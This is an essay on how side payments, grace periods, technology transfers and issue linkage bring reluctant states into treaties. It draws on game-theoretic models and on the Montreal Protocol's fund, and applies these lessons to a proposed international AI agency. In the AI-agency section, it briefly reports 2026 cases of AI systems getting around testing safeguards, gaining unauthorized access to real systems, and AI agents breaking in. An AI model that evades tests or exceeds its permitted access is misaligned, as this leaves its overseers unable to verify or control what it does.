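# Side payments and issue linkage: how reluctant states are brought into new international regimes, and what could bring them into an AI agency

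## Why states stay out of new regimes and what can be offered to them

In 1989 China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, unless richer countries set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. The members created one in 1990, and both states had joined by the end of 1992.

A regime is a set of international rules, usually a treaty, often with an organization to run it. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so founders who need a particular state have to make joining better for it than staying out. They may offer a side payment, which is money or another good given to persuade a state to join, such as the ozone fund. They may also use issue linkage, which makes a deal on one matter conditional on agreement on another. The usual example is Russia's 2004 ratification of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change,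 a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

A deal that covers several subjects links them only if cooperation on one is conditional on cooperation on another. The British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing hardware, defence and the governance of AI, but neither government made its cooperation on one of these depend on the others.

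### Reasons for staying out

Governments refuse treaties for many reasons. Five of them matter most here, because they call for different answers.

The most obvious reason states stay out is cost. A state that complies may have to close factories, buy new equipment, give up an export or hire regulators it does not have, while the benefit is small or decades away. Poor countries are often in this position when a treaty deals with a problem that rich countries caused. Cost is also the objection founders can meet most easily. Once negotiators have a fair estimate of the extra expense, somebody can pay it, reduce it by supplying technology, or spread it out by allowing more time.

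A state may also benefit from a regime and still do better outside it. If other countries repair the ozone layer, a non-member gets the benefit without the expense, because nobody can withhold an intact ozone layer from one country. This is called free-riding. Cash can bring such a state in, but founders may have to cover nearly all of its costs even though it already gains from their efforts, and other states will notice the payment. A members-only benefit is often the better tool. This is a good that founders can withhold from states outside the regime, such as access to a market, a laboratory or a pool of equipment.

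Rivalry is harder to deal with. A state might refuse a treaty that benefits it because a rival would gain more and could turn the difference into military or economic strength. A transfer can even out a difference in money, but usually not a lead in a weapon or a strategic technology, because the leading state might never be able to buy back what it sold. And if both rivals insist on coming out ahead, no payment between them will satisfy both, since any relative gain for one is an equal relative loss for the other. Rivals are more likely to accept limits that bind them equally and that each can check.

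Inspectors who can confirm that a site follows the rules can also learn trade secrets or military weaknesses there. A payment can cover the expense of hosting them, but it does not undo a leak. Negotiators can address this problem mainly through the inspection rules, which set what inspectors may see, who employs them, and whether strong states admit them on the same terms as weak ones. Offers of technology have sometimes helped persuade states to accept inspections. Many states without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, as part of a bargain that also promised them civilian nuclear technology. Most of those states had no weapons programme for inspectors to find, so they gave up less by consenting than a nuclear power would have.

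The remaining objection is that other states wrote the rules. A government that had no part in the drafting may expect the text and any later amendments to favor the drafters. The founders can address this by offering seats and votes and by being willing to reopen the text. Offering money does little to help and can confirm the suspicion that the founders are buying a signature. A share of the regime's proceeds addresses the objection better than a simple payment if the government also gets a say in managing them.

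Money can meet objections about cost, and enough of it can overcome the incentive to free-ride. It can do little about a rival's strategic gains, exposed secrets or exclusion from the drafting. A government usually has several of these reasons at once and may not give the real one, since "too expensive" is easier to say in public than "our rival would overtake us". Making an offer helps to identify the real reason, because a state that turns down full payment of its extra costs either has a reason other than cost or expects a larger offer. In 1989 China and India said what would persuade them to join, which suggests that cost was their main objection, though a state that already meant to join would also have had good reason to ask for money.

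### Five kinds of inducement

| Inducement | What the state receives | Objections it can answer | Where founders have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money towards the extra cost of complying | Cost; free-riding, at a price | Ozone fund |
| Time | A grace period: a delay before obligations bind it | Cost, when delay makes the change cheaper | Ozone and trade treaties |
| Technology | Equipment, training or access | Cost; sometimes intrusive inspections | Civilian nuclear cooperation |
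| Concession on another issue | Something it wants elsewhere | Cost; free-riding; occasionally rivalry | Kyoto Protocol and WTO entry |
| Share of proceeds | Part of the income from a resource | Cost; in part, rules written by others | Genetic resources, deep seabed |

The inducements also differ in what they require of the founders. Cash payments need legislative approval, often every few years. A grace period requires no budget, but the regime works at reduced strength until the period ends, and the states that benefit may ask for an extension. Technology is the hardest inducement to withdraw if the recipient later breaks the rules, because founders cannot take back knowledge once another country's engineers have it. A concession on another issue depends partly on luck, because the founders must control something the reluctant state wants and be able to give it up without losing support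 at home. A share of proceeds is easy to promise before anyone knows whether there will be any, but a cautious government will discount the promise heavily for the same reason.

### Inducements, compliance aid and penalties

Founders offer an inducement to persuade a state to join, while compliance aid helps a state that is already a member do what it promised. An inducement works if the state would not have joined without it, and compliance aid works if the state would not have met its obligations without it. Both can come from the same fund, as they did in the ozone regime, but a fund can succeed at one task and fail at the other. It may pay for excellent projects in countries that would have joined anyway, or it may attract members and then run short of money, leaving them with obligations they cannot afford.

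Inducements make joining a regime better, while penalties make staying out worse, and founders often use them together. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, so China and India had a reason to join besides the fund. Founders have to pay for an inducement when it works, while a penalty costs them little unless the threat fails and they have to carry it out, which is expensive. A state that joins for a side payment ends up better off than if it had stayed out of the same regime, and usually better off than before anyone proposed one. A state that joins to escape a penalty may end up worse off than before, which gives it a motive to comply badly or to leave when the pressure eases.

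Restricting a benefit to members can be an inducement or a penalty. It is an inducement if founders create something new and give it only to members, but it is a penalty, whatever they call it, if they take away something outsiders already had.

### What an AI agency would do, and who has asked for one

The AI agency its supporters propose would be an intergovernmental body that sets standards for advanced AI and verifies that states keep to them. No such agency exists yet. The idea had prominent backers by 2023, although they did not all want the same kind of body. According to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, while Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, proposed something closer to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. UN Secretary-General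 António Guterres also supported a global agency.

In a 2023 paper that Nabil draws on, Ho and colleagues sorted such proposals into four models. A commission would establish expert consensus on the risks and opportunities, a governance organization would set standards and monitor compliance, a collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, and a safety project would do research. "AI agency" here means the governance organization. The other three still matter to it, because founders could offer members access to systems and to shared research.

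The most explicit recent request came in September 2026 from Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), concerns "frontier" models, the most capable ones in existence. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems, and it makes three requests:

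1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

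A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at breaking into computer networks, above which a model would need extra precautions. States would agree on the level in advance, evaluators would test models against it, and governments would meet if a model exceeded it. The word "explore" commits the signatories to very little, and they did not say what the thresholds should be, who would carry out verification, or what would happen to a state that refused verification.

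Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed when the Finnish presidency published the text on 21 September. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. By the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States and China were not among them. Britain, India and Japan had not signed either, so the governments with the most to regulate were absent. The text makes a loose promise to states with few AI developers of their own, through access to evaluation and a wish not to widen the gap in who benefits from AI, but it names no fund or other means of delivering either.

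Two days after publication, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the response of the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position. As Kratsios put it, the American objection was to international authority as such, and a payment would not remove that objection. Yet the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents at about the same time, so the American refusal does not extend to every kind of commitment.

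Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed Guterres, went further than the signatories in one respect. AFP covered her views in a report that Digital Journal ran as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In a fuller version on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she argued that the United States and China must agree on AI's future and should cooperate instead of competing. She acknowledged that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem. Her prospects look poor. The Council held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without choosing anyone, and according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), most diplomats were by then concentrating on two other candidates. One of the remaining contenders, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA.

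Nabil's essay argues largely against the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, whereas much of what goes into AI is digital and easier to obtain. Private companies lead AI development, so an agency built to inspect governments would inspect the wrong parties. Most importantly, the great powers broadly agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was harmful, but they had no such agreement about long-term AI risk. Nabil pointed to a non-binding General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023. India and Russia were among the five states that voted against it, and China was among the eight that abstained.

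Some of this is out of date. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, and governments now have break-ins by AI agents to discuss. The September signatories also put duties on companies at the top of their list. Nabil's first point is weaker than it looks for frontier models, since the essay grants that advanced systems need physical computing infrastructure and that a handful of countries hold the leading capabilities. An agency for those models would have few indispensable members. Their disagreement is the part of the argument that still holds, and a single refusal among so few could defeat the agency's purpose.

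Proposals have multiplied since September without producing an agency. On 9 November France published another declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA complained that it lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways for their separate initiatives to reinforce each other, in a joint statement that also covers hardware and defence and creates no legal obligations.

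Guterres then asked for an AI risk management framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that the framework should have independent oversight and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice, so it still lacks only the standards and the verification.

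The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that he wants an AI deal in 2027, when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The main absentees from the September call, the United States, China, India and Japan, all belong to the G20, so Burnham can raise the deal with them there.

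## When a payment or a linked deal changes a state's decision

### The joining condition

Economists write a state's choice between joining a regime and staying out as an inequality. State i joins if

Pᵢ(n) + sᵢ > Qᵢ(n − 1)

where

- n is the number of members, counting state i;
- Pᵢ(n) is what state i gets as a member, after its costs of complying and before any inducement;
- Qᵢ(n − 1) is what it gets by staying out while the other n − 1 states go ahead;
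- sᵢ is the value to state i of everything the founders offer it for joining.

The smallest offer that meets this joining condition is slightly more than Qᵢ(n − 1) − Pᵢ(n). The existing members can make that offer without a collective loss if state i's entry is worth at least as much to them in total.

Only what depends on joining counts towards sᵢ, so any WTO terms that Russia would have got without ratifying Kyoto count for nothing.

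Treaties on shared problems are hard to achieve mainly because of Qᵢ, the value of staying out. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call an agreement profitable if every member does better than it would if nobody cooperated. They call it stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others carry on, and no outsider would gain by joining. A treaty among all the world's states can be profitable for each of them but unstable, because each would do even better as the only one outside.

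### Why stable groups tend to be small

States join treaties voluntarily, and no third party can reliably make them comply. The economist Barrett therefore concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it in its own interest to take part.

Suppose ten identical states can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and every cut gives every state a benefit of 4. A state that cuts alone loses 6. If all ten cut, each gets 40 − 10 = 30. The table gives the outcomes for groups of different sizes.

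| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 |

An agreement among three members is stable. If one leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing to cut, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. With four members, one can leave and the remaining three will keep cutting because they still gain from it. The state that leaves saves its cost of 10 and still collects 12 from their efforts.

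The stable group is therefore the smallest one whose members gain from cutting, so fewer states stay when cooperation is worth more. If each cut gave every state 6 instead of 4, full cooperation would be worth 50 to each state, but only two would stay, because two are enough to make cutting worthwhile. If each cut gave only 1.1, nobody would gain until all ten had joined, so all ten would join, for a gain of 1 each. According to Sælen's literature review in *Side-payments*, Barrett reached the general result in 1994 that stable groups shrink as the potential gains from cooperation grow. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which uses a similar game, found that full cooperation can fail with three states or hold with 200, depending on the problem.

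In the example, states choose only whether to cut emissions. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) lets them choose how much to emit, and when the states are identical, the agreement still has no more than three members.

Some theorists are more optimistic because they assume that the whole treaty collapses when any member leaves. In the example, that would keep all ten states in, since any state that left would lose its gain of 30. But the nine remaining states would each have to give up 26 to punish the one that left, and it is hard to see why they would.

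### Payments among identical states

To recruit a fourth state, the three members must pay it 6, because it would get 6 inside the treaty and gets 12 outside. Even without the money, the fourth state would be better off joining than if there were no treaty, so the whole payment goes to overcoming its incentive to free-ride. The three can afford this because each gains 4 from the newcomer's cut, or 12 in total. If they split the payment equally, each pays 2 and ends up with 16 − 10 − 2 = 4, twice what it had before.

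However, each payer could now get 12 instead of 4 by leaving. It would save its share of the payment and the cost of its own cut, and the remaining three would still find cutting worthwhile. Carraro and Siniscalco had shown in 1993 that transfers enlarge a group of identical states only if the payers are committed, meaning that they stay in even when they would gain by leaving. In their 1997 review, they accept that such an agreement is only partly self-enforcing. Finus argues more bluntly in *Modesty pays* (2004) that the result follows almost trivially from the assumption of commitment, and that committed payers do not fit the idea of a self-enforcing treaty. That seems right, but the exercise is still useful for measuring the value of commitment.

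If the three founders could bind themselves, they could recruit the other seven states by paying them 6 each, 42 in total. Each founder would pay 14 and end up with 40 − 10 − 14 = 16, compared with 2 in the three-member treaty. Each recruit would end up with 40 − 10 + 6 = 36. Every state would gain, but the recruits would gain far more than the founders, so any state that foresaw this would prefer to be a recruit.

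Hoel and Schneider (1997) modelled this problem formally in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*. The countries in their model differ only in how much they suffer from staying outside, for instance through disapproval or exclusion from trade agreements, and they suffer more as membership grows. Without payments, a country signs if this harm, plus the harm from the extra pollution its departure would cause, outweighs what it would save by staying out. With payments, the signatories compensate every outsider for the output it loses by polluting less, so outsiders cut their emissions at no net cost, while a country that signs has to help pay the compensation.

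Hoel and Schneider find that, under fairly general conditions, fewer countries sign when they expect signatories to pay outsiders to cut emissions, unless every country would have signed anyway. The payments can raise or lower total emissions, because paid outsiders pollute less, but there are fewer signatories and each of them cuts less. If expected payments discourage enough countries from signing, total emissions are higher than if the signatories had promised never to pay.

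This result may not apply widely, because the model pays countries that stay outside, whereas founders can pay only those that join. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also object that the result depends critically on how the model treats the cost of being an outsider. Still, the gap between 16 and 36 in the ten-state example involves neither feature. Paying only members also gives countries a reason to wait for an offer.

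Barrett thinks that compensating payments by themselves have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation states can sustain. On this view, the Montreal Protocol's fund mostly shifted the difficulty to the rich countries, which had to be persuaded to pay for poorer countries' emissions cuts as well as make their own.

Payers might partly bind themselves by paying in advance into a common fund, which then pays recipients when they deliver. Sælen suggests that bodies such as the Green Climate Fund could play this role. The timing of payment also matters. *Financial Transfers*, a game-theoretic paper on climate agreements, compares paying after a country has invested in lower emissions with paying after the reductions have happened. It finds that paying at the investment stage allows the most cooperation, while paying for results costs the least. If the countries that benefit most can commit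 in advance to paying for results, they get both advantages.

Recipients are easier to hold to a bargain than donors, because a recipient that cheats loses its future payments. A donor that cheats saves the money it would have spent on its own cuts and on its contributions.

### Payments among unequal states

Real states are not identical, which improves the prospects for payments. Suppose one rich state gains 12 from every cut, nine poor states gain 1 each, and a cut still costs the state making it 10. The rich state cuts without being paid, for a net gain of 2. No poor state would cut without being paid, even if all the others did. But the rich state can pay each poor state 9, which exactly covers its loss from cutting, and gain 12 from that state's cut. If all ten states cut, the rich state's net gain is 120 − 10 − 81 = 29.

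This payer has a reason to keep paying even without a commitment. If it stops, the poor states stop cutting, and it has no other payer to free-ride on. The poor states' refusal to act unpaid is also credible, because acting would cost them more than they gain.

Barrett developed this argument in "International Cooperation for Sale" (2001). In his model, rich and poor countries choose whether to pollute or abate. Payments have almost no effect when the two types are alike, but when they differ strongly, a stable agreement can include all the poor countries and a substantial share of the rich ones. As Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain it, strong asymmetry in effect commits some countries to staying out of any treaty that offers no payments, so paying them becomes the way to enlarge membership.

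How much payments can achieve depends on how the states differ. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge compared states that differ only in the harm they suffer from pollution with states that differ only in the cost of reducing it. When the harm differs, payments can produce more cooperation the larger the difference is, and one or two badly affected countries make all the payments. When only the costs differ, payments achieve little, because each additional member gives the low-cost countries more reason to leave and the money available to keep them does not grow as fast.

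These results are somewhat fragile. According to Sælen, Fujita showed in 2006 that Barrett's equilibrium exists only within a very narrow range of values and that Barrett's own numerical example is not an equilibrium. Another critic has alleged errors in the published version of Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's paper. Models with two types of country are hard to solve by hand, and researchers have to use simulations for models with dozens of types.

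### Sælen's simulated climate clubs

Sælen built a computer model of 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, using real data on their income, emissions, population and vulnerability to climate change. Each member of a climate club spends 1% of its GDP on reducing emissions. A few "enthusiastic" actors start the club, and the rest are reluctant and join only if they would gain by it.

The club then recruits one actor at a time. For each outsider, the model divides the value of its entry to the paying members by the payment it would need. The club takes the outsider with the highest ratio, pays it just enough to cover its net cost of joining, and repeats until no worthwhile deal remains. Finally, the founders leave if they are no better off than they would be without a club.

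The results depend heavily on the assumed benefit-cost ratio, which is the climate damage avoided if everybody joins, divided by the cost. The table covers the cases where only the founders pay.

| Founders | Ratio of 2: emissions covered, yearly payments | Ratio of 3: emissions covered, yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| China | Club fails | 48%, $40 billion |
| United States | Club fails | 67%, $65 billion |
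| EU | Club fails | 63%, $66 billion |
| United States and EU | Club fails | 87%, $128 billion |
| China, United States and EU | 85%, $115 billion | 95%, $201 billion |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 56%, $27 billion | 62%, $58 billion |

At the lower ratio, China, the United States and the EU attract 85 other actors for 0.26% of their combined GDP. Russia receives the largest payment, $19 billion a year. Japan stays out because it would need $48 billion. Paying large, rich economies with low emissions for their size is generally the worst value, because joining costs them a lot and reduces global emissions only a little.

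Clubs can grow larger if recruits also help pay for later recruits. With this cost sharing, a club started by the United States and the EU covers 95% of emissions at a ratio of 2, where it had failed before. At a ratio of 3, every starting group in the table reaches nearly the whole world. But cost sharing also moves some money from poorer countries to richer ones, because the model divides the cost according to who benefits and poor countries are often the most vulnerable. When Sælen prohibited such transfers, the US-EU club failed again at a ratio of 2, and a club led by China covered 47% of emissions at a ratio of 3 instead of almost all of them.

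Here too, the result depends mostly on differences between states. With the real data, a club of the three largest emitters can succeed at a ratio as low as 1.8. If all 141 actors had the same income, emissions and vulnerability, none of the starting groups Sælen considered would succeed below a ratio of 34.

The simulations give a good idea of what payments could achieve and what they might cost, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would pay. Sælen assumes that the enthusiasts start the club whatever others do, and that they do not leave merely because each could gain by leaving on its own. The ten-state example lacked that commitment. Sælen also assumes that everybody complies and that members agree on how to divide the bill without a damaging quarrel.

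### Linking two issues

Governments rarely pay one another directly in cash, according to *Issue linkage*, a paper from a European research project on trade. They can offer a concession on another issue instead. Suppose states A and B are considering two treaties, with the following gains and losses.

| | Treaty 1 | Treaty 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| State B | −3 | +6 | +3 |

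B rejects the first treaty on its own and A rejects the second, but both accept the package because each state gains more on the issue it cares about than it loses on the other. If A lost 6 on the second treaty instead of 2, linkage would not help. It also would not help if both states lost on the same treaty and gained on the other, since they could sign only the one that benefits them both.

Tollison and Willett made the case for such packages in 1979. As Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, summarizes it, linkage can overcome disputes about who gains when side payments are not available, but it becomes expensive when many parties or interests are involved. Vaaßen also sets out the three types of linkage that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished in 2016:

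- Negotiation linkage puts both issues into one bargain, as in the table.
- Enforcement linkage allows members to punish a violation on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on the other.
- Participation linkage threatens a state with penalties under an existing agreement if it refuses to join another one.

Enforcement linkage helps when one agreement has more deterrence than it needs. Suppose a state would gain 3 by cheating on a trade deal and lose 10 in cooperation, while it would gain 8 by cheating on an environmental deal and lose 5. The environmental deal fails on its own. If cheating on either deal ends both, the state risks losing 15 to gain at most 11, so both deals hold. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power. The paper adds that linkage works even better when the two issues are substitutes, and that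 the effect reverses when they are complements.

Participation linkage deals with free-riding most directly. In the ten-state example, the advantage of staying out of a group of four or more is always 6. A members-only benefit worth 7 to each state would therefore bring in all ten, without relying on payers who might leave. *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2020) simulates a treaty whose members trade freely with one another, charge tariffs on imports from outsiders and tax their own emissions. About 70% of countries joined, compared with two countries in the version without trade. The treaty achieved roughly 60% of the welfare gain from universal membership.

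### What linkage can cost

Linking two issues may gain members for one agreement and lose them for the other. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, studied this with identical countries facing an environmental treaty, which benefits everyone, and a research pact, which benefits mainly its members. The countries first vote on whether to link the two, then decide what to sign, and finally set their policies.

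When linkage brings more countries into the environmental treaty, the linked agreement still has no more members than the research pact would have had separately. Suppose three countries would sign the environmental treaty if it were separate, nine would sign a separate research pact, and seven would sign a linked agreement. Linkage would then add four countries to the environmental treaty but cut two from the research pact.

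Carraro and Marchiori assume that linkage needs a unanimous vote, and that a country supports it only if its worst outcome with linkage beats its best outcome without. Outsiders to the linked deal usually do better than its members, so a country that would have been a free-rider on the small environmental treaty has to gain more from joining the larger one than it loses from the smaller research pact. In the ten-state example, a free-rider on the three-member treaty already gets 12, so the linked treaty would need at least six members before it could pass even the environmental half of this test. Majority voting would make linkage easier to adopt, but the work of negotiating two subjects together would make it harder.

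Later work has not removed the problem. Currarini and Marchiori (2022) found in *Issue linkage* that linking two independent issues does not necessarily improve welfare, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether members can exclude outsiders almost completely from the benefits of the second issue.

Founders can also go too far by forbidding separate agreements on each issue. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, call this a tie-in, as opposed to linkage that states choose freely. In their model of trade and pollution, a tie-in tends to help when environmental stakes are small relative to the gains from trade and outsiders can easily free-ride on others' environmental efforts. It can do harm when complying with the environmental rules is expensive and free-riding is difficult, because a single country may then prefer to stay out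 altogether.

A package is also risky to sign if members cannot leave part of it. Vaaßen describes a 2022 model by Van Long and colleagues in which states commit before they know how each issue will turn out. If one half goes badly for a state, it must accept that half or lose the good one too. In the model, linkage is better than separate agreements only under three specific conditions, and in Vaaßen's own extension it is even less attractive when the same shock can hit both countries. Governments usually keep their agreements separate, which fits this model better than the older theory. Vaaßen also cites some evidence that linkage works when governments do use it. In a 2013 study by Poast of military alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, offers to link trade with security made agreement more likely.

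### Domestic politics and rivalry

Nearly all these models assume that a state has a single set of interests. In practice, the joining condition has to hold for everyone who can block ratification. A payment to the treasury may more than cover a country's costs without compensating the owners of the factories that have to close.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that linking issues counteracts domestic opposition to freer trade by widening what is at stake, and that international institutions make the link more credible. Davis tested the argument on American negotiations with Japan and the EU over agriculture, where governments have found markets especially hard to open. When a package also includes industrial goods, exporters have a reason to lobby against the farmers who want to reject it. Links between domestic and international cooperation can also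 do damage. In the model in *Linkage Politics*, a breakdown of either may trigger a breakdown of the other.

Domestic conflict can make states more willing to join a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politicians who want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to spend more while in office. A treaty helps them bind their successors, so more countries sign than would if politicians had consistent preferences, especially where politics is unstable and polarized.

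The models also assume that a state does not care how much other states gain. If A and B are rivals, and each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, the package in the table is worth 1.5 to each instead of 3, and they still accept it. If each subtracts all of the other's gain, the package is worth nothing to either.

Sælen's actors look only at the effect on their own GDP, which leads to some improbable deals. If the benefit-cost ratio is 3 and all members share the bill, for example, a club founded by China and the EU pays the United States $66 billion a year to join.

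## Paying the costs of compliance: China, India and the Montreal Protocol's fund

Sælen's model assumes that some governments will pay others to join. Governments did so in the ozone regime through the Multilateral Fund, which China and India had demanded. The fund is the standard example of money bringing large, reluctant states into a treaty. According to Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, it had supplied more than $2.5 billion by 2010.

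### Why the 1987 treaty needed China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Their stability lets them drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialized members to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1999, and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay compliance for ten years. Article 4 restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members.

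China and India had done little of the damage. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). The concern was that use in developing countries would grow. Pfluger cites a projection that rising use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 baseline even if all four followed the treaty's rules. Outside the treaty, China was not bound by its ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, and even that ceiling would have allowed the country's 1.1 billion people 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the whole world produced in the early 1970s.

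China and India were also building the capacity to supply CFCs to themselves and others. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites an estimate that the two would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Of the developing countries that produced their own CFCs, only Mexico signed at the start.

### From the London conference to the London Amendment

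At a conference on the ozone layer that Britain held in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund financed entirely by the industrialized countries and asked them to supply substitutes for CFCs free of charge. Chinese delegates formally proposed a fund at the first meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members, in Helsinki later that year. Zhao and Ortolano found in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the Chinese ministries had by then agreed not to sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

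India campaigned for the fund alongside China, but its government worried more about technology. India made its own CFCs, and officials feared that it would end up buying patented substitutes from Western companies. They wanted the technology to make the substitutes, which many of those companies were reluctant to hand over. Both governments argued that the countries that had caused the problem should pay to solve it, and that China and India had to deal with poverty and disease first.

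The sums under discussion were small for a global treaty. A May 1990 note from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), *The proposed tripartite functions in the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol*, summarized the estimates for the first three years. Investment in the countries that had already joined would cost about $120 million. Investment in India, China, Brazil and others would add $100–120 million, and technical help and administration brought the total to $240–260 million. The United States later estimated $150–200 million.

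The United States objected less to the amount than to the precedent. According to DeSombre, it opposed a fund at first because developing countries might then expect one in every environmental treaty, including one on climate change, where the bill would be far larger. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the minutes of the London meeting that June, records that one unnamed "major potential contributor" agreed on condition that the programme create no new bureaucracy, that existing international agencies run it, and that nobody treat it as a precedent for other negotiations.

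On 29 June the members adopted the London Amendment, which gave each side part of what it wanted:

- Article 10 created the fund and committed it to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members. Incremental cost is the extra cost a state bears because it complies, over what it would have spent anyway. The word "agreed" protected the donors, since the fund would pay only for costs that its committee accepted.
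- Contributions had to come on top of existing aid. In return, the donors got a clause stating that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues.
- Article 10A told members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair and favorable terms. This was much weaker than what India wanted, because private companies owned the patents.
- Article 5 acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology arriving. A country that could not comply for lack of either could notify the secretariat, and the other members could not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the case.

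The last provision gives donors a reason to keep paying. A donor that let the fund run out of money would also release the recipients from much of the pressure to comply, and so lose the compliance it had paid for.

India's representative told the meeting that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government. China's representative promised to do the same.

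### How the fund works

1. Industrialized members contribute according to the scale by which states share the UN's own budget, and in the first three years no country paid more than 25%. Of the $53.3 million due for 1991, the United States owed $13.3 million, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. Donors could provide up to a fifth of their share through projects of their own.
2. A developing country that wants support writes a country programme, which states how much of each chemical it uses, how it will reduce that amount and which office will be responsible.
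3. Its firms and ministries then prepare projects with an international agency. The World Bank handles investments, the UN Development Programme does feasibility studies and technical assistance, and UNEP provides information. The UN Industrial Development Organization became a fourth agency.
4. The fund's secretariat checks each proposal and its estimate of incremental cost.
5. The Executive Committee approves or rejects the larger projects, which in the original rules meant those above $500,000.

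Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs. The new coolant costs $300,000 more a year, and the committee agrees to cover two years of that. The new equipment also saves $100,000 in electricity over the two years. The incremental cost is 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = $2.5 million. But if the owner was about to spend $400,000 replacing old machinery anyway, that amount is not incremental, and the grant should be $2.1 million. Only the owner knows what those plans were, so applicants can exaggerate their incremental costs.

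The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither group can spend the money against the other's wishes. Equal voting mattered especially to India, where a vocal minority saw Western money for ozone projects as "green imperialism". Pfluger argues that the money was easier to accept because recipients had a say in allocating it and the treaty recognized that poorer countries deserved compensation.

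According to DeSombre, the committee rejected all the agencies' work programmes at its third meeting because they were confusing and overlapped.

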